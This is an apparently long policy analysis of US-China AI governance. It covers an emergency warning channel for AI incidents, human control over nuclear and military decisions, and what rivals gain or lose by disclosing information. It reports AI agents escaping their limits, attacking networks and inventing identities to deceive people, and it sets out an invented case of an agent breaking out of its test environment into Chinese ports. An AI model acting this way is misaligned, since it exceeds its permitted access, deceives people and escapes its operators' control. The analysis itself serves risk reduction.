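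Al-Sayed points out that some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them, in some cases months later. She argues that a line modelled on the nuclear centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. That is a little too strong, since the country under attack may detect an incident and call first, and even a partly informed government can say what it did not order. But she is right about warnings from the country where the incident began, because its government cannot pass on what it has not been told.

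Existing reporting rules are poorly suited to a warning channel. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to state officials, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour, but they were written for victims of network failures and attacks and may not cover a developer whose agent has escaped into someone else's network. For the channel to work, both governments would need to require developers to report a loss of control to a national office within an hour or two, even when they don't yet know the cause.

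### Which incidents should count

The threshold could depend on the harm done, on what the model did or on whether the incident crossed a border. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 help to compare these rules. In one, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes the other two. In June, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health-statistics service. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code.

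| Threshold | A country reports when | The three incidents of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Losses pass a set level, such as deaths or a long power cut | Probably none | The warning comes after the damage |
| Model behaviour | An agent escapes its limits or resists correction, whatever the damage | Probably all three | Many reports, most of them about minor or contained events |
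| Cross-border spread | The activity reaches, or is likely to reach, the other country | None clearly reached China | Nothing about dangers still inside one country |

A threshold based on harm is the easiest to agree on, because both governments can recognise a blackout. But an attack that has already caused a blackout is the kind most likely to provoke retaliation, and a warning would have been more useful before the blackout happened.

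A threshold based on behaviour gives the earliest warning and the most false alarms. Developers test their agents by giving them chances to misbehave, so a broad rule would require developers to report ordinary test results. Officials who received dozens of harmless notices a month would soon stop reading them closely. But a false alarm on this channel does less damage than one from a missile radar, because the receiver only has to check its networks, not decide whether to fire.

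The most natural test for when to use a warning line between two countries is whether an incident could spread across borders, and this test has a precedent in nuclear safety. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring early notice of accidents whose effects could cross borders and affect another state's safety. The test is technically difficult to apply to software because an AI agent can pass through servers in several countries before it reaches its target, and its developer may not know where it is heading.

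The International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, combine such tests for disease outbreaks. A government must notify the World Health Organization if an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. A similar rule would suit AI. A government would alert the other immediately if an AI agent was beyond its operator's control and had reached the other country's networks, or probably would. The likely harm would determine how senior an official should receive the alert. Escapes that a developer contained at home could wait for a routine exchange every few months.

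Downloadable models need their own rule. Yang reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. If a gang in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack an American bank, Beijing might learn of it only after everyone else had. The country where the model is being run should probably have the duty to warn, with the developer's country asked only for technical help.

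### Who answers the line

Bessent and He have the rank that the officers who ignored earlier calls lacked, but a treasury secretary can't monitor a warning channel around the clock. Each country needs a desk staffed at all hours, a named senior official whom the desk can wake, and a deputy for that official.

The desks should have permission in advance to confirm that a message has arrived and that specialists are looking at it. This would at least keep the other side from mistaking silence for a decision, but it would not solve the problem Freeman describes, since any substantive answer would still have to go up the hierarchy. The two governments could set a limit of 15 minutes for the acknowledgement and a few hours for a first reply, which could be as short as "we see the same activity".

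Choosing the right office is harder. Baptista and Chen report that the arms control department of China's foreign ministry handles AI, while in Washington the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a separate military hotline for AI incidents, because automated attacks and defences could escalate before people had time to intervene. Two lines would be reasonable if the desks had to copy every alert to each other. Otherwise a warning might reach China's ports but not its military.

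### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, an American company is testing an agent that finds flaws in software. At 2 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, which is 3 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, the agent gets out of its test environment and uses stolen account details to rent servers. Within an hour, it is inside the networks of two Chinese container ports, and the cranes there have stopped working.

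Chinese investigators trace the traffic to an American cloud provider. Washington may have ordered an attack, the traffic may be an accident, or a third country may be trying to provoke a conflict between the United States and China. The ports also handle military cargo, so some officers want to strike back at the servers at once. The company tells the American government at 3.30 p.m., and the American desk has to decide what to send.

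| Part of the message | In this case | What Washington risks by sending it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Unauthorised; cause still under investigation | Having to correct itself later |
| System and operator | A test agent run by a named company; control lost at 2 p.m. | Claims for damages, and embarrassment for American AI |
| Reach | Two ports known; others possible | Showing how much it can see of Chinese networks |
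| How to recognise it | Server addresses, stolen accounts, fingerprints of the agent's files | Revealing some of the company's methods |
| How to stop it | Block these addresses and disable one remote-access feature | Pointing to a flaw that American ports may share |
| Action under way | Cloud provider is closing the accounts; next notice in two hours | Promising more than the company can deliver |
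| Request | Isolate affected machines, keep the records, take no action against the servers | Seeming to dictate China's response |

The most valuable parts of the message are the ones Chinese engineers can check for themselves. They can look for the listed addresses in their own records and see whether blocking them frees the cranes. This technical confirmation requires no access to American systems. Kyle Chan, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, and a list of hostile server addresses comes close to that. The software flaw is harder to share, because telling China about it helps the ports but could also help Chinese hackers. Washington might first send only the instructions for blocking the agent, then disclose the flaw once American operators had repaired it.

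A government that had ordered the attack could also claim that it was an accident, so how much the message should reassure Beijing depends on how often an attacker would send the same one. Suppose Chinese officials think that 30 out of 100 such attacks would be deliberate and 70 accidental. If 90 percent of governments would send a bare denial whether the attack was deliberate or accidental, receiving one would leave the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 percent. An attacker has more reason to withhold a message that would help the victim stop the attack. Suppose 90 percent of governments that had suffered an accident would send such a message, but only 20 percent of attackers would. Beijing would then receive 63 of these messages after accidents and 6 after deliberate attacks, so receiving one would lower the chance that the attack was deliberate to about 9 percent.

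Silence after an incident is more suspicious when governments usually report their accidents. With the same numbers, seven accidents and 24 deliberate attacks would produce no message, so after a silence the chance of a deliberate attack would be about 77 percent. If shame or fear of lawsuits kept most governments quiet and only 40 percent reported their accidents, silence would follow 42 accidents and the same 24 attacks, and the chance would be only about 36 percent. A habit of reporting therefore gives each government a reason to keep reporting. Without one, a government can stay silent with less suspicion, and the line may never come into regular use.

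Even a detailed message can be a trick. An attacker could sacrifice its operation against the ports to distract defenders from a second one against the power grid. Beijing should therefore treat the message as a reason to delay retaliation, but keep defending all its systems. The rules also should not require the receiver to send back its own records, because a rival could then use a false alarm to learn how the receiver monitors its networks.

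The line also needs protection, because an AI system can imitate an official's voice and an uncontrolled agent in government networks might alter a message. Sending written, authenticated messages over equipment separate from ordinary networks would reduce both dangers. The teleprinters of 1963 similarly used their own circuits and codes.

### After the first alert

The sender would have to send regular updates until both sides agreed that the incident was over, and then a written account of the cause, the damage and the repairs, perhaps within 30 days. Al-Sayed worries that a channel between governments could hide failures the developer is responsible for. The written account could partly address this by naming the developer and listing what it had changed. But developers that expect to be named have a reason to report late. A sensible rule would penalise late reports much more heavily than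 the accident itself, and leave claims for damages to a separate process so that lawyers don't delay the first warning.

The two governments could also copy the annual review from the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Engineers and duty officers would go through the year's alerts, including the false ones, and the shared record would help the governments adjust the threshold. Christopher LaRoche, whose argument EconoTimes summarises, points out that the two countries lack common criteria for giving notice. Those criteria would be easier to settle by reviewing twenty real cases than in the abstract.

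The channel would not require a treaty, and testing could begin before the governments agree on a definition of an incident. Each desk could send the other a test message at an unannounced hour every week and record how long a person takes to answer. If nobody in Beijing or Washington answers on a Sunday night, both governments would find out before a real incident.

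## Human control over nuclear and other military decisions

A warning about an AI incident helps only if someone can act on it before any weapons are used in response. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached a broader agreement in Shenzhen two years later that also covered other military action. Both governments recorded the Lima position in their own accounts of the meeting, but so far only Bessent has described the Shenzhen agreement.

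### What the presidents agreed

In Lima the two presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that they also discussed weighing the risks of military AI more carefully. The statement covers only the decision itself, not the satellite and radar data that would lead up to it, and does not define human control.

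Beijing may have found the narrow wording easier to accept. Two months earlier, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, the United States had endorsed a text calling for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" would include the warning systems. Fortune (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. China may have had reasons other than the nuclear wording, since the text also covered many non-nuclear uses of AI.

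Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement to CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the presidents met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it, in which "SI" means AI:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
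- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, but its wording implies that the machine decides and the person is merely "involved". The other two cover only major actions, and the last covers only how they start. If a general ordered an attack and a thousand drones then chose their own targets, the general would have complied with the last version but perhaps not the first. Both navies have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and a strict reading of the first version would forbid using them that way. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, so he may not have chosen each word carefully, but no official text is available.

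The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about ensuring that AI "always remains under human control", and presented it as his own view, not as something the two sides agreed. Wang Yi had already used almost the same words about AI development in general on 23 October, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

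Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November, which would have been a natural place to confirm a limit on military AI. The full text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), includes a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks but nothing about AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

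Bessent's account is still plausible. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China had already called for ensuring that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control". Xi could have told Trump the same thing without changing Chinese policy, and Bessent could have taken it as an agreement.

### Three meanings of "human control"

SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) points out that governments have no shared definition of human control or of "human in the loop". Russia has opposed putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define it. The term can describe at least three arrangements.

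| The person's role | What happens | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decides | An officer studies the evidence and chooses whether and what to attack | The evidence may come from a machine that has left something out |
| Approves | A machine proposes a target and an officer accepts or rejects it | The officer may approve out of habit |
| Can interrupt | A machine chooses and attacks unless an officer stops it | The officer may notice the mistake too late |

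The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition under which a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can only interrupt the weapon's operation. Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020) reports that most participants in the international debate consider this too little and think control must mean more than a chance to abort an attack at the last moment.

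Requiring an officer to approve each attack can become almost as weak a control as letting the officer interrupt one. An officer who has to approve 120 targets an hour has 30 seconds for each. If the machine was right about the last 500 targets, the officer has little reason to use all 30 seconds on the next one, yet the records would still show that a person authorised every attack.

The Soviet "dead hand" system, which Rendall and colleagues cite as a precedent for automating launch decisions, shows how little human control can involve. The Soviet Union built it during the Cold War to retaliate if an American strike killed its leaders. By most accounts, the system would check for signs of nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with commanders, then let a few officers in a bunker launch the missiles. Soviet leaders could truthfully have said that people controlled the decision, but those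 officers would have known little beyond the system's readings.

### How AI can shape a president's decision

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. A president has only part of that time to decide on a response, so other people or machines have to summarize a large amount of sensor data in a few sentences. AI could do this faster than human analysts, and SIPRI expects it to improve strategic warning. But the person or system that chooses what goes into the summary also influences the president's decision.

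In September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed it. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm.

Suppose an AI model had combined the data first and shown Petrov only the words "attack, 96 percent likely". It might have discounted the lack of radar confirmation because the missiles would not yet have been in the radar's view. Petrov would still have made the judgement, but without one of the facts that made him doubt the warning. A better model could have recognised the signal as sunlight and never raised the alarm, but the risk is that Petrov could not have told which kind of model he had.

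Using one model to read several sensors can also remove the protection that separate sensors provide. Suppose satellites and radar each raise a false alarm on one day in 100, for unrelated reasons. Both would be wrong on the same day about once in 27 years. If one model interpreted both, and a single flaw caused all its false alarms, both could be wrong on the same day three or four times a year, and each time the president would be told that two systems had confirmed an attack.

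An enemy could cause such errors deliberately. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that people can manipulate advanced AI systems, and warn that leaders who overlook such weaknesses may rely too heavily on AI in a crisis. They grant that decisions handed to AI could also be more rational. AI doesn't panic, but it might miss things that people grasp by intuition.

American policy addresses this problem more directly than the Lima statement does. In its May 2026 report to a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions. Even this promise could be satisfied by either an analyst who checks each AI assessment against the original data or an officer who only reads the assessment aloud. The Chinese white paper called for humans to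 bear "ultimate responsibility", but this does not specify who or what prepares the information. Errors in a warning could become more dangerous for China too, since the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before any incoming missiles have landed.

### An experiment with simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may also ask AI what to do. In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, published the results of 21 simulated crises in which language models led fictional nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played against each of the others six times and against a copy of itself once. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

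On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model chose.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight options for yielding, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

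The experiment is weak evidence of how often AI would start a nuclear war. It had only twenty-one games and no human players for comparison. The models may also have treated the games as fiction, and a game with winners and losers rewards escalation more than real life does. The models' lack of concessions is more relevant to AI advisers. A president who asks a model for five options might get five ways to apply pressure, choose one personally and never learn that the model had left out a compromise. Tactical nuclear weapons are also a current issue, as the United States, China and Russia all want "more usable" ones for regional wars, according to Kimball (2026) in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

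### American and Chinese rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive from 2012, revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive this review in urgent cases. Some defensive systems are exempt from review, including some that protect ships from sudden missile attacks.

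China divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations talks in Geneva, it listed five features of the unacceptable kind:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes in or controls it at any point during its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations.

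Under the Chinese definition, a weapon apparently needs all five features to be unacceptable. Few armies would want such a weapon, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone swarm that selected and killed people without human approval would be acceptable under this definition if its operators could call it back and it could tell soldiers from civilians. China has supported an international ban on unacceptable weapons, which would probably restrict its armed forces very little. The United States has opposed a new treaty. The US directive covers far more weapons than the Chinese definition, but it regulates them without banning them. China has not made public a comparable rule for its armed forces.

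The two countries also use "autonomous" differently, which creates a problem for the Shenzhen agreement. The Pentagon defines a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself as autonomous, even if an operator can override it. China's definition seems to exclude such a weapon if an operator can intervene. If both governments promised that AI would not be "autonomous for major military actions", Americans could take this to forbid a supervised drone swarm in a major attack, and Chinese officers could take it to allow one.

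Neither country has recently led the way at international meetings on military AI. Both supported a general call for responsible use at the first summit in the series, held in The Hague in 2023, but only the United States endorsed the more detailed Seoul text in 2024. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, but the United States and China did not. The United States had thus refused a multilateral text nine months before Bessent announced an agreement with Beijing on a similar subject.

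### The value of a promise that nobody can inspect

Neither government can currently inspect the other's nuclear command system, and satellites could not detect a change in its software. The best argument for the Lima statement is that both presidents have good reasons to follow it even without inspections. A leader who let a machine decide on nuclear war would be giving up the greatest power of the office. The statement is still useful if it convinces each side that the other has kept people in charge, because a government that feared an automatic launch might put its own forces on higher alert.

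The statement could also lead to further agreements. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a network that favours restraint in American foreign policy, published an analysis calling human control a "modest but significant" way into wider arms control talks. Officials in each government can also cite the promise. If a contractor proposed removing a human step to save time, an officer could object that the president had promised to keep it. The US Congress has gone further by making it national policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's nuclear orders.

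Critics can reply that a promise of human control is hardest to keep in a crisis, when it matters most. A government might fear that an attack would destroy its leaders or missiles before it could respond. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and it might be in that position if American AI could find its submarines or mobile launchers. China could then remove the human step without anyone outside noticing, and a rival that had trusted the promise would be less prepared than if it had never received one.

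The history of the older pledge in the Shenzhen declaration supports both sides of this argument. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles, with inspections on each other's territory. In January 2022 the five main nuclear powers repeated the pledge. Within two months, Putin had invaded Ukraine and put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. After the three presidents repeated the pledge in Shenzhen, Kimball called this "positive" but wanted "much more than rhetoric", according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

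In 1985 American and Soviet negotiators were already working on arms treaties, so they could build on the pledge in those talks. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put human control into practice. The dialogue on nuclear risks promised in Shenzhen could take up the subject, but it has no start date.

The case for an unverified promise is much weaker for conventional weapons. An army that waits for a person to approve every shot could lose to one that doesn't, so both sides would have a strong reason to break the promise, although Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" over AI. National laws could make the promise more credible. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants Congress to require a human in the loop and supports a proposal by Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic member of Congress,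 for oversight of military AI. Such a law would not bind China, but its text would be public and American courts could enforce parts of it. The two governments could also publish Bessent's sentence in English and Chinese, with the same definitions of "major", "autonomous" and "involved".

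## What rivals gain and lose by revealing information

A government can make its promises about AI more credible by letting a rival check them, but the rival may learn things that would help it in a war. United Nations inspectors in Iraq faced this problem in the 1990s. They needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces to be sure he had given up his banned weapons, but anyone who knew how his guards protected the palaces would have found it easier to kill him. Even without inspectors, information can speed up a race if it shows a state that its rival is only slightly ahead.

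### Two conditions for an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom negotiate the outcome that an arms race would give them, though in principle they could do so and save the money. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman consider fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, incomplete because a state could let inspectors go anywhere at any time, and the inspectors would discover cheating at once.

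Their own explanation is that an agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency.** Monitoring must make cheating so likely to be caught that the monitored state would rather keep its promise.
- **Security.** Monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned, by attacking or by building more weapons.

More openness makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, because inspectors can also learn other secrets kept at the sites they visit. If they learned only whether a state was complying, some level of openness would always meet both conditions, however tempting it was to cheat.

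The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or easy to mistake for civilian products, because inspectors have to look harder for them. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons. AI is closer to cyber weapons, since its civilian and military uses share hardware. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that banning the whole technology would make cheating easier to spot, but states don't want to lose its civilian uses. For example, the great powers of the 1920s could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles, but this would have badly damaged their economies.

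### An invented example

Suppose China promises not to build an AI system for attacking power grids and lets American inspectors into a share of its data centres. Keeping the agreement is worth 10 to each government. Without inspections, American spies would catch cheating 20 percent of the time, and each tenth of the data centres that China opens raises that chance by 8 percentage points. Cheating is worth 25 to China if it goes undetected and nothing if the Americans catch it.

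The inspectors also learn how China defends its data centres. If the United States broke the agreement and exploited what it knew, it would gain 4 with no inspections, plus 1 for each tenth of the data centres opened to inspectors. The last column of the table uses 1.5 instead of 1, perhaps because the same data centres also run China's air defences.

| Data centres open | Chance of catching cheating | Value of cheating to China | Value of breaking the agreement to the US | The same, with more secrets on site |
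|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| 50% | 60% | 10 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 55% | 64% | 9 | 9.5 | 12.25 |
| 60% | 68% | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| 70% | 76% | 6 | 11 | 14.5 |

With the original numbers, the agreement holds if China opens between 50 and 60 percent of its data centres. Below 50 percent China would do better by cheating, and above 60 percent the United States would do better by exploiting what it had seen.

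If the sites held more secrets, the United States would break the agreement at any level of openness above 40 percent, while China would still cheat at any level below 50 percent. No level of openness would work, even though neither government had become more hostile or more tempted to cheat. An inspection method that caught as much cheating but revealed less could make an agreement possible again.

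Only China makes a promise in this example, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states can arm.

### How well the history fits

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. In recordings captured later, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A Chinese or American refusal to open an AI laboratory to inspectors would be similarly hard to interpret.

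Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. Factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military supplies were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Officials worried that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

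In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept such visits to its own factories. Under a narrower method in the 1987 treaty, a sensor at one production plant would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals were mainly hiding incompetence, so inspections would embarrass the armed forces more than weaken them.

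The documents make a good case that negotiators worried about this trade-off, but it is less certain how often it was decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented. They also argue that full inspections would have avoided the Iraq war, which would be true only if American leaders would have accepted a disarmed Saddam. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can also make arms control possible, according to a summary by New Books Network.

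### When learning a rival's position calms a race

The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI, so they also have to consider what information does to an unrestricted race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger. In the earlier model the team with the best performance always wins. The newer one adds luck. If one state's performance, after subtracting its precautions, exceeds the other's by L, its chance of winning is

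1 / (1 + e^(−mL))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. Suppose the lead is 0.2. If m is 2, the leader wins about 60 percent of the time, and if m is 20, about 98 percent. Skipping precautions gains a state little in the first race and almost everything in the second.

The paper compares the same three levels of knowledge as the earlier model. A race in which no state knows even its own capabilities is always at least as safe as one with private capabilities, where each state knows only its own. When capabilities are private, the main danger comes from weak states that take risks to make up for being behind. When capabilities are public, it comes from states that discover they are almost level and cut precautions to get ahead.

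Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In the main simulation, where enmity is 0.9, the two are equally dangerous when m, which measures decisiveness, is about 6. A lead of 0.2 then gives a state a 77 percent chance of winning. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because a state that is far behind can see that a gamble is unlikely to succeed. In all three situations, the danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each state's precautions then protect it less.

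In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when American officials learned the truth, the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Revealing the real numbers might have slowed the build-up. But the Soviet satellite Sputnik, launched the same month as the boast, accurately and publicly showed that the United States was slightly behind, and Washington made its own satellite programme a priority and launched a satellite four months later.

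The other two cases are calmer. Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have accepted a treaty against acquiring them. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The paper's cases show how the model could apply but don't test it, because there is only one for each combination of secrecy and distance. South Africa is the weakest example, because it was never close to the superpowers in nuclear strength. The missile case is as much about a false boast as about secrecy.

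A race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the range was much narrower, and the United States was spending more and keeping more secret. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

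For AI, the value of m depends largely on what the winner gains. In a race for the world market, a slightly better model may win some customers but leave plenty for its competitors, so openness about capabilities is probably calming. If both governments came to believe that the first AGI would bring lasting dominance, the narrow gap on public rankings could make them hurry. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype about fast, certain progress, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. AI has advanced much faster since then, which makes the highly decisive case harder to dismiss. Roussel and colleagues similarly find that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing, while moderate doubt makes a pause easier.

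Knowing what a rival is doing can help even when knowing its strength does not. In the model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk of disaster would each stop if the others did. If they can't reliably see each other stop, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going, hoping another will give up first. A leader can also trade knowledge for restraint. In the agreements that *The IAEA Solution* examines, the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that promises not to develop a dangerous technology.

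### Warnings that advertise progress

A laboratory whose model can break into widely used software has a strong reason to warn its maintainers, but the warning also shows competitors that such a model is possible. When Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in common software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem for two laboratories.

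In the model, a warning proves that a danger exists without giving performance figures. The competitor still infers that the sender may be advanced and sometimes does its own research sooner. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often than others.

Rewarding laboratories for reporting dangerous findings can therefore make the competitor speed up more often. Suppose 12 of every 100 dangerous findings lead to a public warning, and the competitor speeds up after half of the warnings. Over a wide range of cases in the model, raising the reward for reporting by half would produce 18 warnings, and the competitor would speed up after three-quarters of them, so the number of times it speeds up would more than double, from 6 to 13.5. The warnings would be as accurate as before, and the same share would come from advanced laboratories, so an observer who studied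 only the warnings would miss the effect.

Ding's other results favour disclosure. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk, even after accounting for the competitor's response. Adding a confidential channel to public warnings also makes the competitor less likely to speed up after each public warning. This is a reason to keep technical details shared through the US-China incident channel private, although the model covers companies, not governments.

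Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. Another case offers better evidence that laboratories respond to news of progress. OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

### What different kinds of information reveal

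Whether a disclosure helps or harms depends partly on its subject.

| Information | Who gains from it | What may leak | Could a rival expose a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | People who need to prepare defences, and competitors trying to catch up | What is possible, and the size of the lead | A boast, once outsiders can use the model; a hidden capability, rarely |
| Safety practices | Both countries, because an accident could hurt both | Weak safeguards and gaps in security | Partly, by repeating tests on released models |
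| Military doctrine | Both, if it prevents a misreading | Slow steps in command, and how far a rival can go before forces respond | Seldom before a crisis |
| Incidents | The country in danger, and the sender if it avoids retaliation | Software flaws and failures of control | Often, by checking the victim's own records |
| Intentions | Both, if each believes the other | Promises that a rival can exploit | Only through later conduct |

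Safety practices are the easiest to share, but some details should stay private. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) suggests that companies publish a summary of how they guard against misbehaving AI, but describe their defences against disloyal employees in a confidential annex for regulators. A thief could use the details in that annex to get around the defences.

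States also need to be careful about what they reveal of their doctrine, meaning how their armed forces plan to fight. Publishing a rule that a person must approve every attack on a nuclear-armed state would reassure a rival. But if the rule also included how long approval takes, such as ten minutes, the rival would know how long it had to strike first.

In a race for dominance, a country's intentions matter most and are the hardest thing to prove. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to overrun them. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how American models should behave. But training does not always make a model follow its specification, and a public promise of restraint might help adversaries coerce the United States. The paper suggests that an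 agreement among several countries could support stronger commitments than one country could make alone.

### What American companies publish

American developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. California's law SB 53 makes part of this disclosure compulsory. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following a year later, according to the National Law Review.

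The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the law's main duties, which fall most heavily on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators.

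Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions where they can safely do so, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules reflect the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control.

SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report violations. This gives a foreign government some reason to trust what the companies publish. But the maximum penalty is only $1 million, and reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Legislators also dropped an earlier proposal for independent audits starting in 2030. As Delaney and colleagues point out, companies must follow their own safety plans, but neither SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for such plans.

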